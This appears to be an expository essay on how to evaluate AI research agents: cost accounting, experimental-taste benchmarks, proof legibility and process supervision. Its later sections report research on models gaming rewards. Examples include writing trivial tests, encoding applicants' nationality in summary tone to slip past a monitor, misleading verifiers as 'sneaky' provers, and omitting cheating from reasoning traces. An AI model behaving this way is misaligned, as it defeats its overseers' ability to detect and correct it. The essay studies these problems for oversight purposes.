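DeepSeek's correct answers cost the least, although it solved only about half the problems. Astra's are cheaper once checking an answer costs more than about $1.20. Astra solved every problem DeepSeek did, plus 22 others to which DeepSeek's low price doesn't apply. Each agent attempted the problems only once under these conditions, so small differences may be due to chance.

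Averages can hide how much costs vary from task to task. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, Astra at its highest setting had a median cost of $15.24 per task and a mean of $26.91. One task in twenty cost about $91 or more. A budget for 100 such tasks based on the median would be $1,524, but the actual cost would probably be about $2,700.

On the hardest problems, failed attempts can account for nearly all of the cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Astra's 66 failed attempts each reached the $300 limit, so they cost $19,800 in total, or $9,900 for each conjecture it resolved. Reporting only the cost of the two successful attempts would leave out at least 97% of the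 spending on Astra.

Even a full average can understate the cost of a small improvement. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil's solutions cost $210 each on average, but it solved only two more problems than the far cheaper Astra. Those two additional solutions in effect cost about $926 each.

### Measuring how well a researcher chooses experiments

Machine-learning experiments use a lot of computing power, so a researcher who chooses them well gets further on the same hardware. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which they call experimental taste. They regard it as one part of research taste, which also includes picking interesting problems.

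The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, which are secret to prevent contamination. In an example task that was written but not used, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts good text in each language.

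The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate agent called the Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. This stops a model from scoring well just because it is a good programmer. One AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports in which the Coder gives research advice. A run ends after 40 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

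Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to direct the same Coder within the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models were scored on their average over six attempts per task, so the comparison somewhat favors the experts.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needs to reach a score divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach the same score. Suppose both runs last 40 hours. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after ten hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the runs with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. They compare very weak and very strong models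 with models closer to their own level, then convert the results to the expert scale.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals extend below 1, so they may be no more efficient than the experts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from the comparison hardly changed their results.

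Opus 5.5's cost advantage was much larger. Its runs cost $282 on average, of which 40 hours of GPU time would account for $100. The experts' runs cost $9,123, mostly salary at $119 an hour.

### Efficiency sped up while final scores did not

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, counting a deliberately weak submission as 0 and the expert's as 1. Progress on that measure, however, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend.

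Both trends can be right because improvements usually get harder to find as a run goes on. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better result doubles the measured efficiency. Similarly, in the real figures, the final score rose 13% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the multiplier grew 2.7-fold, from 0.84 to 2.30.

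The compute multiplier better shows how much sooner a laboratory could reach a given result on the same hardware, while the final score better shows how good a result it would get from a fixed budget. Research results did not improve as fast as the three-month doubling might suggest, but the improvement in final scores may also have sped up a little. The test for a break pointed to the same date, December 2025, though a pattern that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

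The multiplier counts only GPU time, so a model can raise it by spending more on something else. Jaffe and Sherburn tried making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. Its estimated efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and its total cost rose by 53%. That could be a good trade for a laboratory that is short of GPUs but a bad one for a laboratory that is short of money. (The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, also allows for no gain at all.)

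### Optimisation or taste

A critic could say that this tests optimisation, since the models only try to raise a score on a problem someone else chose. Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this, and attribute the progress so far to shallow and moderate optimisation, such as better tuning and fairly difficult adaptations of known methods.

A language model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Some tuned a standard recipe, others combined known components, and a few changed a component's structure. None had a structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, since 20% of their submissions were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% had a modified component. The tasks may leave little room for invention, so the results can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

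The experts showed better judgment about noise than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

The models were also told how their work would be scored, which researchers often don't know. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

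Other benchmarks test the choice of problem more directly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also describe Jaffe and Sherburn's finding as growth in AI's ability to direct its own research. That description is too broad, because people gave the models every problem in that study.

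*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The team estimates that other researchers would agree on 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as people at choosing broad directions but much worse at choosing concrete approaches.

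These two benchmarks reward agreement with people, so a model with unusually good ideas could score badly. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by scoring experiments on their results. But problem choice is hard to score this way, because it may take years to find out whether a new research question was worth pursuing.

### Counting a researcher's hours

When people and AI systems work together, the scarcest resource may be the person's time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model.

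People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a 1.8x speed-up. This comparison is easier to interpret because the task was fixed. In ordinary work, a researcher with a better assistant may take on harder projects, so comparing hours per project could hide the benefit.

The study compares one AI system with another, so it doesn't show how much either saves compared with working without AI. It also covers only one task, which has an easily measured goal. The 1.8 figure measures human hours saved, so it isn't comparable with Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3, which measures GPU time saved.

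### Chollet's argument and cost on leaderboards

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose two players with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice games and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more training data.

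Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the tests, lists the cost per task beside each score. In December 2024, it reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much computing. A leaderboard without costs could make the second result look like the work of a better model.

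General leaderboards also publish costs. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for Claude Fable 5.2, which led the firm's index in November. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as much text as the median system. O'Shei suggests using it for work that can run overnight, such as searching for formal proofs.

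Chollet defined efficiency in terms of how much experience a system needs to learn a skill, while cost per task measures what it costs to use the skills the system already has. A model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles might solve a new one very cheaply, but that would be poor evidence that it learns efficiently. Contamination can also make a system look efficient, since recalling an answer takes much less computing than working it out.

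### The case against crediting efficiency

The same system can cost different amounts to run. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a subscription that covered all of GLM 5.3's work, which would have cost $683 at the usual rates. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the Researcher's model fees about fivefold by storing and reusing text more effectively, with no difference in measured performance.

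Prices can even determine whether a result counts. The evaluation in *FrontierMath Erdős* began before OpenAI had published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so it used another model's price to enforce the $300 limit. Astra disproved a third conjecture, but the run cost $405 at Astra's actual price, so the benchmark excluded the result from the main score.

The published costs also leave out training. AlphaProof's three days on a problem came after a long period of training on other problems. Developers can often make each answer cheaper by spending more on training, and an evaluator who sees only the cost per answer will record this as a gain in efficiency. There is also no obvious way to divide the training bill. A $100 million bill adds ten cents to each answer if it is divided among a billion answers, but $100,000 to each proof if it is divided among a thousand proofs.

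The cost of a proof doesn't affect whether it is true, which is a good reason to report cost beside a result instead of combining the two in one score, as *TRACE* does. A combined score would be lower for a valuable discovery that was expensive, even though people might never have found a cheaper way to reach it.

Cost becomes relevant when someone has to decide what to attempt next, and the right measure then depends on what they need to know.

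| What someone wants to know | Suitable measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least one of several attempts succeed? | pass@*k* | The work of finding the successful attempt |
| How much should I budget for one good result? | Cost per success, including failures and checking | Training, and problems the system can never solve |
| How much sooner could we reach a given score on the same hardware? | Compute multiplier | The model's own thinking and the researcher's pay |
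| How good a result will a fixed budget buy? | Final score at that budget | How early in the run the system reached it |
| How much of a researcher's time will a better assistant save? | Human hours needed to match a given result | Computing and model fees |
| How quickly will the system learn something new? | Experience needed to acquire a skill | The cost of using the skill afterwards |

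## Whether people can follow the work

A correct result that took few resources to produce may still take people months to understand. Researchers call work "legible" when people can follow it, but they use the word for three different things.

Suppose someone asks a model whether 2,491 is prime, and it answers that it isn't, since 2,491 = 47 × 53. That write-up is readable because anyone can multiply the factors and check. The trace behind it could be an orderly list of divisions by 3, 7, 11 and so on, or it could be harder to read, with pages of half-finished notes in the model's own shorthand. Even an orderly list may not be faithful. If the model remembered the factors from its training data and wrote out the divisions anyway, a reader could follow every line and still be wrong about where the answer came from.

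Mathematicians who complain about the AI proofs of 2026 are mostly complaining about the write-up. Someone who wants to know how a system finds its results needs a readable trace that accurately records what the system did.

### The dispute over proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because nobody has to take it on trust. Mathematicians often rely on theorems from outside their own fields, but in principle any of them could check the proof themselves. That works only if people can understand the proof and share its ideas. On this view, the Riemann code doesn't meet this standard, even though it has passed a computer check.

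De Toffoli and Duede grant that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why these proofs still work is that someone could, in principle, write them out formally, which makes the formal version look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

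In his essay Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail and come away convinced that it can't happen. A certificate would give them the same conclusion without that experience.

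The checker is an unusual kind of authority, since anyone with a large enough computer can rerun it. But rerunning it doesn't explain the theorem. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark about the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Others think that a proof is meant to establish the truth, and that the explanation can come later. Hilbert's definition of a proof, which Nesterov quotes, doesn't mention understanding. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean code for two AI proofs in complexity theory certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally require. A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof would remove that assumption from all of them.

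Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a middle position. He thinks knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof isn't illuminating. But if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood why the answer was true.

Much of this argument is older than AI. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map. Appel and Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the result was controversial. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston thought that few people had doubted the theorem, and that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared this to printing out the first 10,000 primes and finding that the list wasn't what you wanted after all.

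People now quote Thurston against AI proofs, often without mentioning that he was defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) explains. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised intuitive or speculative mathematics and used his geometrization conjecture, about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they praised his essay but thought it steered the discussion away from reliability and from the goal of a proof in the written record. Thurston was answering a complaint in 1994 that mathematicians were offering insights without enough written proof, whereas critics in 2026 object that AI proofs give too little insight. He wanted both proof and insight, and wrote that he wasn't advocating any weaker standard of proof.

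The two sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that nobody can yet explain why. In practice, they disagree about credit. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He is concerned that mathematicians have long used solved problems as a proxy for their other goals, including understanding, and that AI can now solve problems without advancing those goals. This is a good reason to give more credit for explanation, but a weaker reason to hold back a true theorem that other people could already use.

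### Why AI proofs can be hard to read

Tao describes AI-written mathematics as nearly flawless in spelling, grammar and formatting. But it often spends pages on trivial steps and passes quickly over the new ideas, and it may not explain how the result relates to earlier work. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz reacted similarly to OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her text message comparing the proof to something written by a person on psychedelics.

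In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a more systematic difference. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, citing only the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Euclid's own proofs, in a classic English translation, averaged 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 702 for Claude Fable 5.1.

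Definitions and basic assumptions made up about 40% of the citations in the AI proofs, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Roughly half of the extra citations were to results that the human proof relied on indirectly. Where Euclid used an established proposition, the models often went back to what it was based on. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up".

Part of the difference may be that the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves basic assumptions unstated. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as the human proof and differed only in how much detail they cited. Li and colleagues report that the pattern held when they changed the prompts, but they didn't test whether readers found the AI proofs harder to follow.

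There is reason to expect that they would. In the 1980s, Stan Letovsky wrote a thesis on what it means to understand a computer program. His software searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a short reference to a library, which made the program shorter and expressed it in ideas the reader already knew. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests applying this to proofs. He considers a proof easier to understand if it is short relative to a library of shared definitions and theorems.

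Suppose a proof uses Pythagoras's theorem three times, and proving the theorem takes 40 lines. Proving it each time takes 120 lines. Proving it once and then citing it takes 43, counting one line for each citation. If readers already know the theorem, the three citations are enough. An AI system that proves well-known results from scratch, or repeats an argument instead of naming it and citing it, therefore gives readers much more to read.

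Letovsky admits that comprehensibility may depend on more than length. But if he is even partly right, an unreadable proof may have a much shorter equivalent that people or AI systems could search for. The Riemann proof is a promising candidate for such a search. Alpöge first said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. According to Landymore, Alpöge later admitted that this was a joke and said the real length was 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary.

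### How long a proof stays unreadable

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's Unique Games proof and got one. Even experts had found the original, released less than two weeks earlier, hard to read. A rewrite still needs checking, because the original's Lean code doesn't cover the new text.

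A readable account of the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about the limits of quantum computers, appeared almost as soon as the proof was announced. David Turturean found the proof with a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence and a non-public Anthropic model. He shared it with four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who worked to understand it with help from Anthropic's public models. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), organises the proof into four main steps and connects each one to existing research. It gives a weaker numerical bound than the original proof to make the key ideas clearer.

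Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2009. In Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson writes that he hasn't understood the proof yet. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because other experts have gone through it and understood it.

In another case, people rewrote the AI's work before posting the result. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson's post on the complexity proofs quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas. They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

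Human proofs can be hard to read too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls a handwritten manuscript that his adviser gave him in 1985. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. Fortnow had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

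These cases are good evidence against the claim that AI proofs must stay unreadable. But they involve important results that experts were eager to understand, and most results get less attention. If each of the 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release needed four people for a month, all of them would take 124 person-years. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can write them up well. Gasarch reports that OpenAI has promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative to help mathematicians examine and build on AI results.

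Thurston's early career shows what can happen when nobody makes results easy for others to follow. He quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a style that assumed background many readers lacked. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed this partly on how hard his proofs were to learn and partly on how little credit seemed to be left for anyone else.

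### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

The most direct way to measure legibility is to test what readers can do with the work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. Such a test has to include wrong solutions, because otherwise a reader who accepts everything would get a perfect score.

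The team at OpenAI first trained a GPT-4-family model solely to get right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Later, they became largely unintelligible. People took longer to judge the solutions and made more mistakes. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The team then tried to preserve legibility with a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct. A larger model, the prover, then writes solutions and earns a high reward when they convince the verifier and fit its assigned role, which is "helpful" for correct solutions and "sneaky" for wrong ones. A new verifier then trains on solutions that include the latest misleading ones, and the cycle repeats.

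Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. By the end, the helpful solutions were as legible as those the model wrote before training, and far more of them were correct. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

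The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because a model that small can't check the work at all. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

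The models and problems were much simpler than those of 2026, and the training needed an answer key, which open problems lack. The test also measures whether people can spot errors, not whether they learn anything. Fortnow could have passed such a test on the 1985 manuscript and still had no intuition to offer.

### What a readable trace can hide

In that experiment, the solution was also the model's written reasoning, so the results apply to traces too. Training on answers alone can make a trace unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting a model reason in one text and present its proof in another. Readers then get a clear proof, but it may tell them little about how the model reached it.

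Making the trace readable doesn't solve this problem. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether people can check a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". To test faithfulness, an evaluator has to change something that might influence the answer. For example, the evaluator could add a note to 100 multiple-choice questions saying that a professor prefers option C. Suppose the model gives the same answers when asked twice without the note, but switches to C on 30 questions when the note is added. If only ten of those 30 traces mention the professor, the other 20 leave out something that affected the answer, however clearly they read.

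Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar omissions without planting a hint. Wu and colleagues showed that a Qwen model wrote coherent working for problems it had memorised. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. But traces can also be revealing. In one, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of a program had introduced a parameter that wasn't mentioned in its task.

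An admission of recall in a trace is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a model recalls half of its answers, mentions this in 30% of those cases, and never claims to have recalled an answer that it worked out. A mention then proves that the model recalled the answer, but without one, the chance of recall falls only from 50% to 41%.

### Clear write-ups produced afterwards

A good write-up helps people even if it reveals nothing about how the system found the result. Other researchers can check and teach Blanc and colleagues' four steps, and perhaps reuse them on another problem. But the same four steps could describe a proof found through one good idea or after 10,000 failed attempts, so they are weak evidence of how the system found it.

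People also leave most of the search out of their papers, but Tao thinks traces of it often remain, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and show where the author struggled. Authors can describe their false starts too, while current AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem. If an AI system polishes a proof, the hard steps may look as easy as the routine ones. Idrissi adds that polish can make a gap harder to notice.

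Readers can learn more about how a system found a result from its prompts, its logs and an account of what people contributed than from a clear explanation of the result. Khanna, Putterman and Song, for example, supplement the explanation of their algorithm with a short note that names the model they used and describes their own part.

### Reporting legibility beside the score

Legibility depends on the reader as well as the work. Thurston could explain some parts of his geometrization proof to topologists in two minutes but would have needed an hour with analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true. Legibility can also improve after the system has finished. Claude's rewrite of the Unique Games proof may have made it easier to follow, but it didn't make OpenAI's model better at finding proofs.

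For these reasons, it is usually better to report legibility and capability separately than to combine them in one score. An evaluator should say who the readers were, how long they had, and how often they judged sound and flawed work correctly. Separate scores are useful for different decisions. Suppose model A is right on 90% of problems and readers judge its solutions correctly 60% of the time, while model B is right on 80% and readers judge its solutions correctly 90% of the time. A is the better choice if there is a reliable answer key. If people have to rely on their own reading, they will accept 54 right and 4 wrong solutions per 100 from A, and 72 right and 2 wrong from B.

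Legibility belongs in the score when explaining is part of the task. Tao notes that referees in First Proof's second round graded exposition as well as correctness. Without an answer key or proof checker, an evaluator may be unable to score capability until someone can follow the work.

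## When grading the route improves oversight and when it backfires

Examining how an AI system reached a result takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if the evaluator can learn something from it that the result doesn't show. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a precise version of this idea in 1979, while studying how an employer should pay someone whose effort the employer can't see. Under his informativeness principle, an extra signal is worth using only if it provides information about the worker's actions that the result doesn't.

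Let *a* be what the worker did, *x* the result and *y* the extra signal. The signal is useless when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x* | *a*)

Only the second factor depends on what the worker did, and it doesn't contain *y*. So once the employer knows the result, the signal can't change anyone's view of the worker.

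Suppose a landowner judges a farmer by the harvest. A rain gauge is useful even though the farmer can't control the rain, because ten tonnes is impressive in a drought and poor in a wet year. A second gauge beside the first adds nothing. A research agent's score can depend on a lucky random seed, much as a harvest depends on rain, so a log that shows how much scores vary between identical runs helps an evaluator judge a high score. But if Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, the log of the search adds no evidence about whether the theorem is true.

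The principle applies to a worker with only one kind of effort. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when there are several kinds, rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure leads workers to shift effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. The employer sometimes does better to weaken the reward. A model rewarded for tidy reasoning could likewise learn to write tidier reasoning without getting better at research, which is why Open-Endedness Bench gives no credit for a statement that the agent never tested.

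### A route check before and after training

Suppose 1,000 results pass a result check, and 100 of them are invalid. A route check then flags 80% of the invalid results and 5% of the valid ones. If the evaluator rejects every flagged result, 45 valid results are lost, and 855 valid and 20 invalid ones remain. The invalid share of accepted work falls from 10% to 2.3%.

Now suppose the developer trains the system against the check until the check catches only 20% of invalid results. Then 80 invalid results get through and make up 8.6% of the accepted work. The evaluator still loses 45 valid results, but now catches only 20 invalid ones.

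The evaluator could have a person review the flagged results instead of rejecting them. Before training, the person would review 125 results and find 80 invalid ones. After training, they would review 65 and find 20, so finding each invalid result would take about twice as many reviews.

This assumes that training doesn't change how often the system produces invalid work, but a system could learn to make fewer mistakes as well as to hide them. If it produced half as many invalid results, they would make up 4.2% of accepted work, which is better than 8.6% but still worse than the 2.3% with the untrained system and the working check. To get back to 2.3% with the weakened check, training would have to cut invalid results from 100 per thousand to about 27. A developer who trains against a route measure is relying on an improvement of that size, and can no longer use the measure to tell whether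 it happened.

In 2025, researchers found that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its reasoning trace can hide misconduct without removing it. Since then, the usual advice has been to keep some measures of the route out of training.

### The safety case for supervising the process

The advice can sound like an argument against process supervision in general, but process supervision also has a strong safety argument in its favour.

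Many important tasks have no result that anyone can check in time. A long-range forecast or a policy recommendation may take decades to prove right or wrong, so nobody can train a system on thousands of such outcomes. Advocates of process supervision would break these tasks into short ones that people can judge. For example, someone who wants to know whether a vitamin prevents migraines could find the trials, set aside the badly designed ones, and weigh the rest. A reader can judge each of these steps without knowing whether the vitamin works.

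The other half of the argument is that judging the route can reduce gaming. A system that learns from outcomes learns whatever raises the *measured* outcome, which may include interfering with the measurement, and a more capable system will find more ways to interfere. If people instead understand the role of each part of a system, and developers judge each part by how well it fills that role, no part is rewarded for tampering with a distant result.

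There are at least two serious objections. The first is competitive pressure, since a company can usually improve its scores by training all the parts together on the final outcome, after which the parts may no longer have roles that anyone can describe. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole have already overtaken systems assembled from parts that people designed. The second is that people can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. A procedure with thousands of simple steps can fail in ways nobody expected, and sometimes the easiest way to predict a system is to know which outcome its training rewarded.

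### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to stop a model from learning plans in which one step sets up a later cheat, even if nobody can recognise the cheat.

Such plans arise easily in ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions. Each action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so at step *i* the model learns to maximise

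*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

where *T* is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) An action that earns nothing by itself can still pay off by making later steps easier to game. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards. The model maximises only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

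In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, so a model could write ten correct tests that all had the same answer. If the problem were to recognise prime numbers, for example, every test could use a number that isn't prime, and a program that always answers "no" would pass. Ordinary training produced this kind of cheating. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model did, but higher on a hidden set of good tests.

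The loan experiment is more relevant to the worry about traces. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training soon stopped triggering the monitor, but its decisions were still better than they could have been without information about nationality.

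The model had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. Two applications described a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and differed only in whether the teacher was Welsh or English. In the data, the Welsh applicant was accepted and the English one rejected. The English applicant's summary dwelt on how little money was left over, while the Welsh applicant's summary didn't. When the team swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and was about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

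The model still used the hidden code when the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. This suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment does show that a monitor can read the whole text and miss the information that decides the case.

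A third experiment used an agent in a simple grid world instead of a language model. The agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed only one block into the hole, as intended.

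MONA works only if the approval comes from a forecast. When approval instead depended on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the model in the loan experiment learned to write summaries that steered the copy, and the hidden code reappeared. Step labels made by sampling continuations have the same problem, since they also score a step by what follows from it.

### What MONA gives up

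A model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Sometimes the lost reward would have come from cheating, but it could also have come from a good idea that the overseer didn't understand.

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because no human overseer would have approved. That would be a pure loss in Go, where the rules define winning perfectly and nobody needs to understand a move to see that it led to a win. When the reward is only a proxy, however, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand might be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer often can't tell which.

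MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have special-cased the tests. A model trained with MONA also still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for early 2025 systems and advised developers to monitor those systems more closely first.

The experiments are small. The two with language models have only two steps each, and in the programming one, the team had to tell the model before training that it was a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. The experiments show that the method can remove a particular incentive, but we don't yet know how much useful ability a research agent that works for days would lose.

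### People who answer for their methods

Employers, courts and hospitals have long had to choose whether to judge people by their results or by how they made their decisions, and psychologists have studied both approaches.

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of risky decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would probably help him but kills 8% of patients, and his physician decided to go ahead. Students rated the decision as better when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. This effect is called outcome bias. Students who were asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings, but it did.

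A grader who knows that an AI system got the right answer may well read its reasoning too kindly. If so, the route grade partly repeats the result grade and, by Holmström's principle, is less useful. An easy remedy is to hide the result grade from the grader, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their LLM judges. Hiding the answer is harder, because a grader often needs it to spot a subtle mistake.

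Judging people by their process can also change how they make decisions. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that people who expected to be judged on their decision process put less money into a failing investment than people who expected to be judged on the outcome. Someone judged on the outcome has a reason to keep investing in the hope of a recovery.

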